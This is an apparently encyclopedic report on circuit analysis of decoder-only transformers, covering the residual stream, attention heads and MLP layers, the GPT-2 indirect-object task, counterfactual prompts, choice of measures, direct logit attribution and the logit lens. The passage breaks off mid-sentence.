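# Circuit analysis of decoder-only transformers: how attention heads and MLP layers produce an answer

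## What a circuit is, and the model it is drawn on

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a neural network produces a particular kind of output. Researchers treat the network as a graph of small computing parts, look for the few parts and connections that produce that output, and try to say what each of them does. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. This report covers decoder-only transformers, the architecture of the GPT models and of most large language models since. Such a model takes in a text and scores every piece of text that could come next.

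The idea of a circuit came from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights between neurons in a vision network and found, for instance, a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. They called such a group of linked neurons a circuit. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to language models by rewriting the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that is easier to break into parts.

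### One prompt through the model

An English speaker continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always does the same. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 100,000 sentences of this form, and it scored the recipient's name above the giver's in 99.3% of them.

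The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. This prompt has fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. An embedding matrix holds a vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a second table holds a vector for each position. The sum of the two, $x_i^0$, is the starting vector at position $i$. The starting vectors for the two occurrences of "John" therefore differ only in the position part.

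Twelve layers follow, numbered 0 to 11. Each contains twelve attention heads and then one MLP layer (a small feed-forward network), and each of these components adds a vector of its own to the one already at the position. Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and $\mathrm{head}_i^{l.h}$ and $\mathrm{mlp}_i^l$ for what the components add there. Then

$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^l + \sum_{h=0}^{11} \mathrm{head}_i^{l.h}, \qquad x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^l .$$

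Because every step is an addition, the whole run unrolls into one sum:

$$x_i^{12} = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} \mathrm{head}_i^{l.h} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} \mathrm{mlp}_i^l .$$

The final sum has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The running sum is called the residual stream. It carries results from earlier components to later ones and does no computing itself. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later one adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, clearing space for other information.

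To get an answer, the model normalises the final vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token. The result is a list of about 50,000 logits $z$, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}} .$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so the odds of "Mary" against "John" depend only on the difference between their two logits.

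In GPT-2, every head and MLP layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. To produce it, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division rescales the whole vector by a number that varies with the input, which makes contributions from different layers harder to compare. The equations below leave out normalisation and the constant bias terms, as most of the literature does.

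Llama 2 and other newer models drop the mean subtraction (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Many also encode position inside the attention computation instead of adding it to the embedding. These models still keep the running sum that circuit analysis depends on.

### What a head adds, and what an MLP layer adds

An attention head moves information from one position to another. Its computation splits into two parts with separate weights. One part settles how much position $i$ draws on each position $j$, and the other settles what comes across. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, with vectors as rows, the first part is

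$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top} .$$

Here $x_i W_Q$ is the query of the receiving position and $x_j W_K$ is the key of the source position. Their dot product is a score for the pair, and $d_h$ is the width of the head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The softmax makes the weights $A_{ij}$ positive and sum to one for each receiving position. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second "John" can thus receive information from the first, but the vector at the first "John" does not depend on the second.

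The output of the head is then

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O .$$

$W_V$ compresses the source vector from 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ expands the result back to 768 so that the model can add it to the residual stream. If a head at the final "to" put all its attention weight on "Mary", its output would be the residual vector at "Mary" times $W_{OV}$, regardless of why the weight fell there. When the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are held fixed, the head is a linear function of the vectors it reads, which makes it far easier to study than most parts of a neural network. But the attention weights come from a softmax over products of residual vectors, so a change earlier in the model can shift them.

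No software multiplies out the two 768 by 768 products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ in normal use, because that would waste a great deal of computation. They are tools for analysis. (Elhage and colleagues call them the QK and OV "circuits", a narrower sense of the word than the one this subject now mostly uses.)

The heads of one layer add independently, which is not obvious from the usual description of a transformer. In that description the model joins the 64-number results $r^0, \dots, r^{11}$ of the twelve heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. But one can cut that matrix into twelve blocks of rows, one per head, and then

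$$\left(r^0, r^1, \dots, r^{11}\right) W_O^{\mathrm{all}} = r^0 W_O^0 + r^1 W_O^1 + \dots + r^{11} W_O^{11} .$$

The single large multiplication only makes the computation faster. All twelve heads in a layer read the same $x^l$, so a head can affect other heads only in later layers.

An MLP layer works inside one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by an input matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function $g$, and multiplies by an output matrix:

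$$\mathrm{mlp}_i^l = g\left(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} W_{\mathrm{in}}\right) W_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_u n_u w_u .$$

In the second form, $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, and $w_u$, a row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, is the fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion to its activation. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, four times the width of the residual stream. The layer's output is again a sum, but because $g$ is nonlinear, we cannot split a neuron's activation into a share for each earlier component as we could with a linear function. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress on them.

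### Why the last position gives the answer

GPT-2 computes logits at all fourteen positions. The logits at the first "John" score candidates for the next token, which in the text is "went". Only the logits at the final "to" score candidates for the token that follows the prompt.

That vector starts as the embedding of the word "to" at position fourteen, which contains nothing about Mary, John or a drink. MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so all information about the names has to arrive through attention heads, in one step or several. For example, an early head might record at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and a later head might copy that information to the final "to". Whatever layer 11 adds at the first thirteen positions has no effect on the answer, because there are no later heads to move it to the final position.

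### From a chain of layers to a graph

The equations so far describe a chain. Layer 0 hands a vector to layer 1, layer 1 to layer 2, and so on, and that is how the software runs. But take head 9.6, which is head 6 of layer 9. The vector it reads is a sum of 118 terms, namely the embedding and the thirteen outputs of each of the nine layers before it. Its query is a linear function of that sum, so the query too is a sum of 118 terms, one for each earlier component:

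$$x_i^9 W_Q = x_i^0 W_Q + \sum_{c} \left(\text{output of } c \text{ at position } i\right) W_Q ,$$

where $c$ runs over the heads and MLP layers of layers 0 to 8. One can therefore draw a line from each of them straight to head 9.6, including those many layers back. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorized view of the transformer. It computes the same function as the chain. What it adds is a separate name for each interaction between two components, which in the chain are all mixed together in one vector.

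In this graph the nodes are the components, plus one node for the input embedding and one for the logits. An edge is the path by which one node's output enters another node's input. Researchers usually count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, because a component that changes where a head attends plays a different part from one that changes what the head carries. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the number of edges in GPT-2 small at 32,491, and the figure follows from the architecture:

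| Receiving node | Separate inputs | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads (query, key, value) | 432 | 31,320 |
| 12 MLP layers | 12 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 1 | 157 |
| Total | 445 | 32,491 |

With one input per head instead of three, the total would be 11,611. The size of the graph, and the share of it that any circuit takes up, therefore depend partly on how inputs are counted.

A still finer drawing separates every complete path from input to logits. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model of two layers, each with a single head that only applies its OV matrix. Its logits are

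$$x W_U + x W_{OV}^0 W_U + x W_{OV}^1 W_U + x W_{OV}^0 W_{OV}^1 W_U ,$$

a direct path, a path through each head alone, and a path through both. The number of paths multiplies with each layer. In GPT-2 small a path can pass through any one of twelve heads in a layer or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP layer or skip it, which gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths in all. Most work therefore stays with components and edges.

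### The circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Definitions vary slightly. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the subgraph responsible for the behaviour, while Hanna and colleagues require the smallest subgraph whose behaviour on the task matches that of the whole model. The basic usage has changed little since. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as the subgraph causally responsible for a specific behaviour. All 32,491 edges exist whatever the prompt, so selecting some of them does not show that they cause the behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the model's activations.

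The claim also depends on the choice of nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as a separate step before any search. Nodes can be smaller than heads and MLP layers, down to single neurons or learned features. They can also be specific to a token position, so that head 9.6 at "to" and head 9.6 at "store" count as two nodes. Wang and colleagues defined nodes by position in their circuit for the Mary and John task. The circuit includes 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in the model, but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs.

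Some circuits are much sparser. GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. For that behaviour, Conmy and colleagues' search program kept 68 edges, about 0.2% of the graph. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but it is still commonly used to test new methods. For example, Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to find circuits on the same 158-node graph.

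A circuit diagram should let someone predict what the model will do on inputs that were not used to draw it. Wang and colleagues concluded that their circuit picks out the name that has appeared only once. If so, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model more likely to answer "John". When they put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the rise. The share rose as predicted, but "Mary" still had the higher probability on most of the prompts that repeated it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that some of the heads attend to the added "Mary" in a way their analysis does not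 cover.

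## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts and the measure

A circuit explains one behaviour, so researchers must define that behaviour before they look inside the model. They choose a task, write prompts for it, pair each prompt with an altered version, and choose a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. All of these choices affect which heads and MLP layers the analysis identifies as important.

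### A task the model can do

A search program will return a circuit for any set of prompts, including prompts the model gets wrong, so the first step is to check the model's accuracy. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on four tasks. One is the Mary and John task, known as indirect object identification. The others are addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. The table gives the share of test prompts each model got right when it always output its most likely token.

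| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Multiple choice | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Subtraction | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Science, easy | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Science, hard | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

GPT-2 small is good at identifying indirect objects but fails at multiple choice. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions is 0.30 even when we compare only its scores for the four answer letters, and guessing would give 0.25. A multiple-choice circuit found in this model would show how it produces something close to a guess, not how a model answers such questions. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits, they kept only the indirect-object task for GPT-2 small.

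Llama's low figure of 0.71 depends on the scoring method. When Mueller and colleagues compared only the two names, Llama chose the right one every time, so on the 29% of prompts counted as wrong, some third token must have scored higher than both names. Comparing the two names is the relevant test for a circuit that explains the choice between them. Wang and colleagues used the same test for the 99.3% they reported for GPT-2 small.

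The model should also perform well on the altered prompts. Qwen-2.5 answered every multiple-choice question correctly when the options were labelled A, B, C and D, but its accuracy fell to 0.52 when random letters replaced those labels. Comparing those two sets of runs would mostly show the difference between succeeding and failing at the task.

The answer should be a single token, because the logits at the last position score only the next token. Mueller and colleagues checked every name against the tokenizers of all four models. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1 encode a numeric answer as one token, but Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split it into digits. If the correct answer is 91 and the altered prompt's answer is 98, both begin with the token "9" in Gemma-2, so the difference between their logits at the last position is zero whatever the model has computed.

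Finally, the prompts should share one structure, and there should be many of them. Averaging over many names, places and objects reduces the effect of any one of them, and a shared structure means that a given position, such as the tenth token, has the same role in every prompt. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates. Because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another, they averaged activations only within a template.

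### The counterfactual prompt sets the question

Much of what GPT-2 small computes on the Mary and John prompt is unrelated to choosing between the names. For example, it computes that the text is in English and that the word after "to" probably refers to a person. A counterfactual prompt keeps such things the same and changes only the information under study. Researchers run the model on both prompts, copy activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. Copying a component's activations can change the answer only if they differ between the two runs.

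*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of prompt pair affects which components patching finds. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, and pairing it with an Italian translation finds those that store the language. Neither pair would reveal a component that only registers that the sentence states a location, because all three prompts do so.

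For the Mary and John task, three changes to the names give three different comparisons:

| Change | Prompt | Right answer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | |
| Both names replaced | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | Alice | Which position holds the repeated name |
| The two names swapped | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | That position, and the pair of names in the text |
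| One name changed | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The whole first clause |

Replacing both names shows where the model represents the names' identities. A head that only detects that the second name is repeated behaves the same way in both runs, so the comparison excludes it. Swapping the names also excludes components that only detect that Mary and John are present, leaving those that tie a name to its role as giver or recipient.

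The last prompt differs from the clean one only at the tenth token. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, activations at the first nine positions are identical in both prompts, and any difference in later activations must start at the tenth, where a name is repeated. This comparison is good for finding heads that detect the repetition. But it changes both the correct name and that name's position, from the second token to the fourth, so it cannot show which of the two a head passes on. Wang and colleagues built further counterfactuals to separate them. For instance, swapping the names in only the first clause moves "Mary" without changing the answer.

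Researchers sometimes remove the repetition altogether. Mueller and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name, which leaves the prompt with no right answer. Wang and colleagues replaced all three mentions with unrelated names. They needed average activations that contained no information useful for the task, and an average over ordinary prompts would still have encoded that some name occurs twice.

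The way the prompt is changed can affect which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether copying activations finds the heads already known from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Three of those heads copy the right name to the final position. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they replaced the names in the first clause instead. They suggest trying several changes to the prompt where the task allows it.

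The two prompts should also match in format. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a test on Gemma-2 2B of a method that picks out features by contrasting two sets of prompts. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions, and the method failed completely when the contrasting set was ordinary web or encyclopedia text. The features it picked out could not be specific to sycophancy, because only one set was multiple choice.

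The same approach works for longer outputs if one studies a single token within them. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, did this for models such as Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, prompted to write out logical deductions step by step. To study how a model selects the next rule, they copied the content of a rule that the deduction uses into an unused rule, then gave the original rule a condition that the facts do not meet. The prompt keeps its length and layout, but the correct rule number changes.

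### Measuring the answer

Four measures are common. The logit difference is $z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$. The answer probability is $p(\text{Mary})$, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gets the answer right. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution $P$ of the normal run with the distribution $Q$ after an intervention:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

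It is zero if nothing has changed and grows with any change, helpful or harmful, to any token.

Which component appears to matter can depend on the measure. For example, an invented model has two heads, A and B, and a vocabulary of three tokens, two of which are names. Disabling head A lowers the logits of both names by 2. Disabling head B raises the logit of "John" by 2.

| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | $p(\text{Mary})$ | Top token | KL divergence |
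|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 60% | Mary | 0 |
| Head A disabled | 1 | −2 | 2.5 | 3 | 18% | the | 0.47 |
| Head B disabled | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 51% | Mary | 0.12 |

Head A has no effect on the logit difference, while head B has a large one. On the other three measures, head A has the larger effect. Head A helps the model produce a name at all, and head B helps it choose the right name, so logit difference is the useful measure for studying how the model chooses.

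Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference between Mary and John partly because it cancels out any effect that raises the logits of all names equally. A head with that effect may be important, but it is not part of the mechanism that distinguishes Mary from John.

Zhang and Nanda also prefer logit difference because probability can hide heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two of these, 10.7 and 11.10. After they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a head's normal activation could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to meet their detection cutoff, so they missed that head. When they used three unrelated names instead, the probability was 0.05%, and they missed both heads. Logit difference can fall below zero, and they detected both heads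 with it in both cases.

The choice of measure can also change a conclusion about where in the model a computation happens. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. An earlier hypothesis that factual recall happens at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger when the effect is measured by probability.

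Heimersheim and Nanda also argue that, because the residual stream is a sum, each component's output adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, apart from normalisation. Its effect on probability, however, depends on everything else in the sum. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Accuracy can also miss a head's contribution. The mean logit difference of GPT-2 small on this task is 3.56, so on a typical prompt, removing a head that contributes 1 could leave accuracy unchanged because the same name still gets the higher logit. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy is better suited to testing a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

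Logit difference can mislead too. Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the counterfactual, and an intervention on the counterfactual run damages the model so badly that both names get the same logit. The difference rises to 0, which looks as if half of the clean behaviour has returned, though the intervention has given the model no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also recommend using several measures, since each adds little computation once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when they disagree. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a paper on multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities, on the grounds that they give complementary information.

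### Common faults

A name that splits into two tokens causes two problems. If the name is the answer, the logits at the last position score only its first token, which other names may share. If it comes early in the prompt, it shifts every later token by one position. The tenth token of the clean prompt is the second "John", but if the first name has two tokens, the tenth token is the comma. Copying activations position by position would then put a comma's activation where a name's belongs. This error typically shows up as a large effect at positions where the two prompts have the same wording. The toolkit of Seth and colleagues discards misaligned pairs by default. Tokenizers also differ between models, so *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a separate set of prompts for each model.

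A measure saturates when it stops responding even though the model is still changing. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the natural log of that probability, as *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out, but requires the token's logit to rise by about 9.2 relative to all other tokens. On a plot of effects by layer, saturation looks like a plateau in the later layers. If the logit difference keeps rising over those layers, they are still contributing.

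Averages can hide prompts on which the model fails. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the Mary and John type, and it produced the right name on 79.7% of them. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts whose object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Over five random draws of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, including an ordinary continuation such as "the car", so the result does not show that the model preferred the wrong name. It does show that objects which look interchangeable may not be, so it is worth breaking accuracy down by template and by word before averaging.

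A model may use different mechanisms for different prompts even when it answers them all correctly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by the fraction of the model's logit difference that it reproduces on its own. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the circuit found on the mixture had combined two mechanisms and still scored well.

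That mixture was deliberate, but Rai and colleagues found signs of the same thing within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, such as prompts with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first box in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can do the same job, so the failures may partly reflect noise in the search. A drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is harder to explain that way. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one and looking for a separate circuit in each group.

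## Dividing the answer's logit among heads and MLP layers

Direct logit attribution divides the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" among the components. It needs only one run of the model and changes no activations. Because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, one can apply it to each term of the residual sum separately and add up the results.

### The derivation

Let $x$ be the final residual vector at the last position, and let $o_c$ be the vector that component $c$ adds there, counting the embedding as one of the 157 terms. With the fixed steps of the final normalisation folded into $W_U$, only the division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, remains. Let $d$ be the column of $W_U$ for "Mary" minus the column for "John". Then, apart from a constant that is the same for every prompt,

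$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \frac{x \cdot d}{\sigma} = \sum_c \frac{o_c \cdot d}{\sigma} .$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution. It is positive if the component's output points towards "Mary" and away from "John", and zero if the output is perpendicular to $d$, regardless of the output's length. Replacing $d$ with the column for "Mary" alone would divide up that token's logit instead.

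The equation is exact when $\sigma$ is the value from that run. Each term only approximates how much the logit difference would fall without that component, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum and removing one output changes the divisor for all the others. Direct logit attribution leaves out this change by holding $\sigma$ fixed.

### A worked example

An invented model has a residual stream of three numbers, two heads and one MLP layer. It normalises by dividing by the root mean square, as Llama does. Its unembedding difference is $d = (2, -1, 0)$. The last two columns show what happens when we delete one output, keep the others fixed and recompute the scale.

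| Component | Output | Dot product with $d$ | Contribution | Logit difference without it | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.4, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3.36 | −0.72 |
| Head A | (1.5, 0, 0.5) | 3 | 2.27 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1.5 | −1.13 | 3.22 | −0.57 |
| MLP layer | (0.8, −0.4, −0.5) | 2 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| Sum | (2, 0.5, 1) | 3.5 | 2.65 | | 1.78 |

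The root mean square of the summed vector is $\sqrt{(4 + 0.25 + 1)/3} \approx 1.32$. Dividing each dot product by 1.32 gives the contributions, which add up to the logit difference of 2.65.

Without head A, the remaining outputs sum to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a root mean square of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.5. The logit difference is therefore 1.0, a drop of 1.65, although attribution credited head A with 2.27. At the old scale the difference would have fallen to 0.38. But removing head A made the vector shorter, so the model divided what was left by a smaller number. If $r$ is the sum of the remaining outputs and $\sigma'$ the new scale, the gap between credit and drop is

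$$r \cdot d \left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right) = 0.5 \times (2 - 0.76) \approx 0.62 .$$

The embedding contributes nothing directly to the logit difference, but removing it raises the difference by 0.72. Most of the embedding's length comes from its third number, which has no weight in $d$ but still increases the divisor. GPT-2 has neurons that work this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a final-layer neuron with a large output vector that hardly changes the order of the logits. When active, it sharply increases the normalisation scale, which shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the model less confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) traces the output of such neurons to roughly a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream, which the unembedding maps to nearly zero. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features,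 Not Bugs* (2025) reports learned features that seem to work the same way. Direct attribution assigns close to zero to all of these neurons and features.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in GPT-2 small. Using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the researchers subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual vector and recomputed the scale. The heads' contributions differed from the resulting changes by 49% of the average change. The error fell to zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to divide by a constant. A control fine-tuned with ordinary normalisation had an error of 58%, so the extra training did not remove the error.

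That 49% applies to the logit of a single token. The error is proportional to what remains after the removal, so it should be smaller for a logit difference of 3 or 4 than for a single GPT-2 logit, which can be tens of units from zero. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found a related problem when removing components from GPT-2. In a typical 39% of cases, the removal appeared to hurt the prediction when measured by the predicted token's own logit but not by its lead over the strongest rival, or the reverse. Removing components rescales all the logits together, which affects the difference between two logits much less than it affects a single logit.

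### Dividing a head's contribution by source token

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution divides further:

$$\frac{o_{\text{head}} \cdot d}{\sigma} = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{A_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot d}{\sigma} .$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this form to compare how much two groups of input tokens add to the next token's logit.

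By the middle layers, the vector at a position also contains information from other tokens, so its contribution to a logit can't all be credited to the token at that position. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, corrected for this by estimating how much of each intermediate vector comes from each input token. If "upon" makes up half of a vector that contributes 10 logits and a quarter of one that contributes 4, the method credits it with 5 + 1 = 6 logits. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and the corrected method traces the difference mainly to "report", which the verb must agree with. The correction helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

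Measuring contributions by source token can also reveal heads that attention weights miss. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) gave models long texts with questions whose answers required an inference, such as answering "Yuki" when the relevant phrase in the text is "Eiffel Tower". They scored each head by how much it added to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text. To test the ranking in Qwen3-8B, they replaced the query vectors of the top 50 heads with averages. The score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Doing the same to the 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which looks for attention to copied tokens, left the score at 0.292.

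### Reading the residual stream layer by layer

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It shows what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing. For the logit difference, the reading at layer $l$ is

$$\frac{x^l \cdot d}{\sigma_l} = \frac{1}{\sigma_l} \sum_{c \text{ before } l} o_c \cdot d ,$$

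where $\sigma_l$ is the scale of the vector at that point. The lens therefore gives a running total of the direct contributions, rescaled at each layer. If both heads in the worked example come before the MLP layer, the readings are 0 after the embedding, 1.22 after the heads and 2.65 at the end. The 1.22 does not reveal that one head raised the difference and the other lowered it. For that we need the contributions of the separate components.

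The lens adds a view of the prediction as it forms. Because it scores the whole vocabulary, it can reveal a token that leads halfway through the model but that nobody thought to include in the comparison. It also shows the depth at which the answer takes the lead.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used both methods to study sign errors in mathematics. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, gave 323 instead of 83 for a determinant because it wrote one minus sign where a plus belonged. They replayed such solutions in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and used the lens to track the written sign's lead over the other sign. Depending on the model and the task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70–100% of the errors. But in some Qwen cases, the minus already led at the embedding, before any layer had run, because of the token just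 before the sign. That lead disappeared in the middle layers, and the sign settled only in the last 5% of the network.

Attribution then identified the individual layers behind what the lens showed only as a late rise. In Llama-3.3-70B, the last MLP layer raises the logit of whichever sign the model is about to write. In Qwen, MLP layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus even when the model writes a plus, and layer 77 counteracts them. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell from these results whether they could change the outcome. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in Llama's integrals. It corrected almost none in Phi-4, where the decision also came late but the contributions were spread over about 15 layers.

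The logit lens assumes that an intermediate vector is already in the form that the unembedding reads, and early vectors often are not. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, the residual stream first pointed towards the token the model would go on to predict at layer 8. The tuned lens, proposed in 2023, tries to fix this by training a matrix $M_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer, so that

$$\operatorname{softmax}\left(\operatorname{norm}(x^l M_l + b_l)\, W_U\right)$$

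comes as close as possible to the model's final output. This gives better early predictions, but a trained map can also extract information that the model itself has not yet turned into a prediction. Oskin avoids it for another reason: the lens is then a second model that one has to understand as well.

Neither lens says how much each layer contributes to the final probability, and direct attribution divides only logits. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, tries to divide the probability itself. The method starts from integrated gradients, which add up an output's gradient along a path between two inputs. Here the path runs through the residual vectors of successive layers $l_1, l_2, \dots$, and the output is $p_l$, the probability that the logit lens gives the target token at layer $l$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral along each segment is the difference between its endpoints:

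$$\text{contribution of layer } l_k = p_{l_k} - p_{l_{k-1}} .$$

These contributions sum exactly to the change in probability between a baseline vector and the final layer. Each is the difference between successive logit-lens readings, so they share the lens's weakness in early layers. They also do not separate heads from MLP layers.

The result also depends on which layers one includes. For the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" in Llama-3.2-1B, Nguyen credits layer 12 with 0.96 of the probability of "capital". Layer 12 is the first layer listed, so its share includes everything the layers below it did. The word was therefore readable by layer 12, but earlier layers may have produced it. Nguyen proposes testing the method by removing layers and checking whether the probability falls where the scores predict, but has not yet reported such a test.

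### Direct contribution and causal effect

Direct attribution leaves out everything a component does through later ones. In a short note, Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a) ,$$

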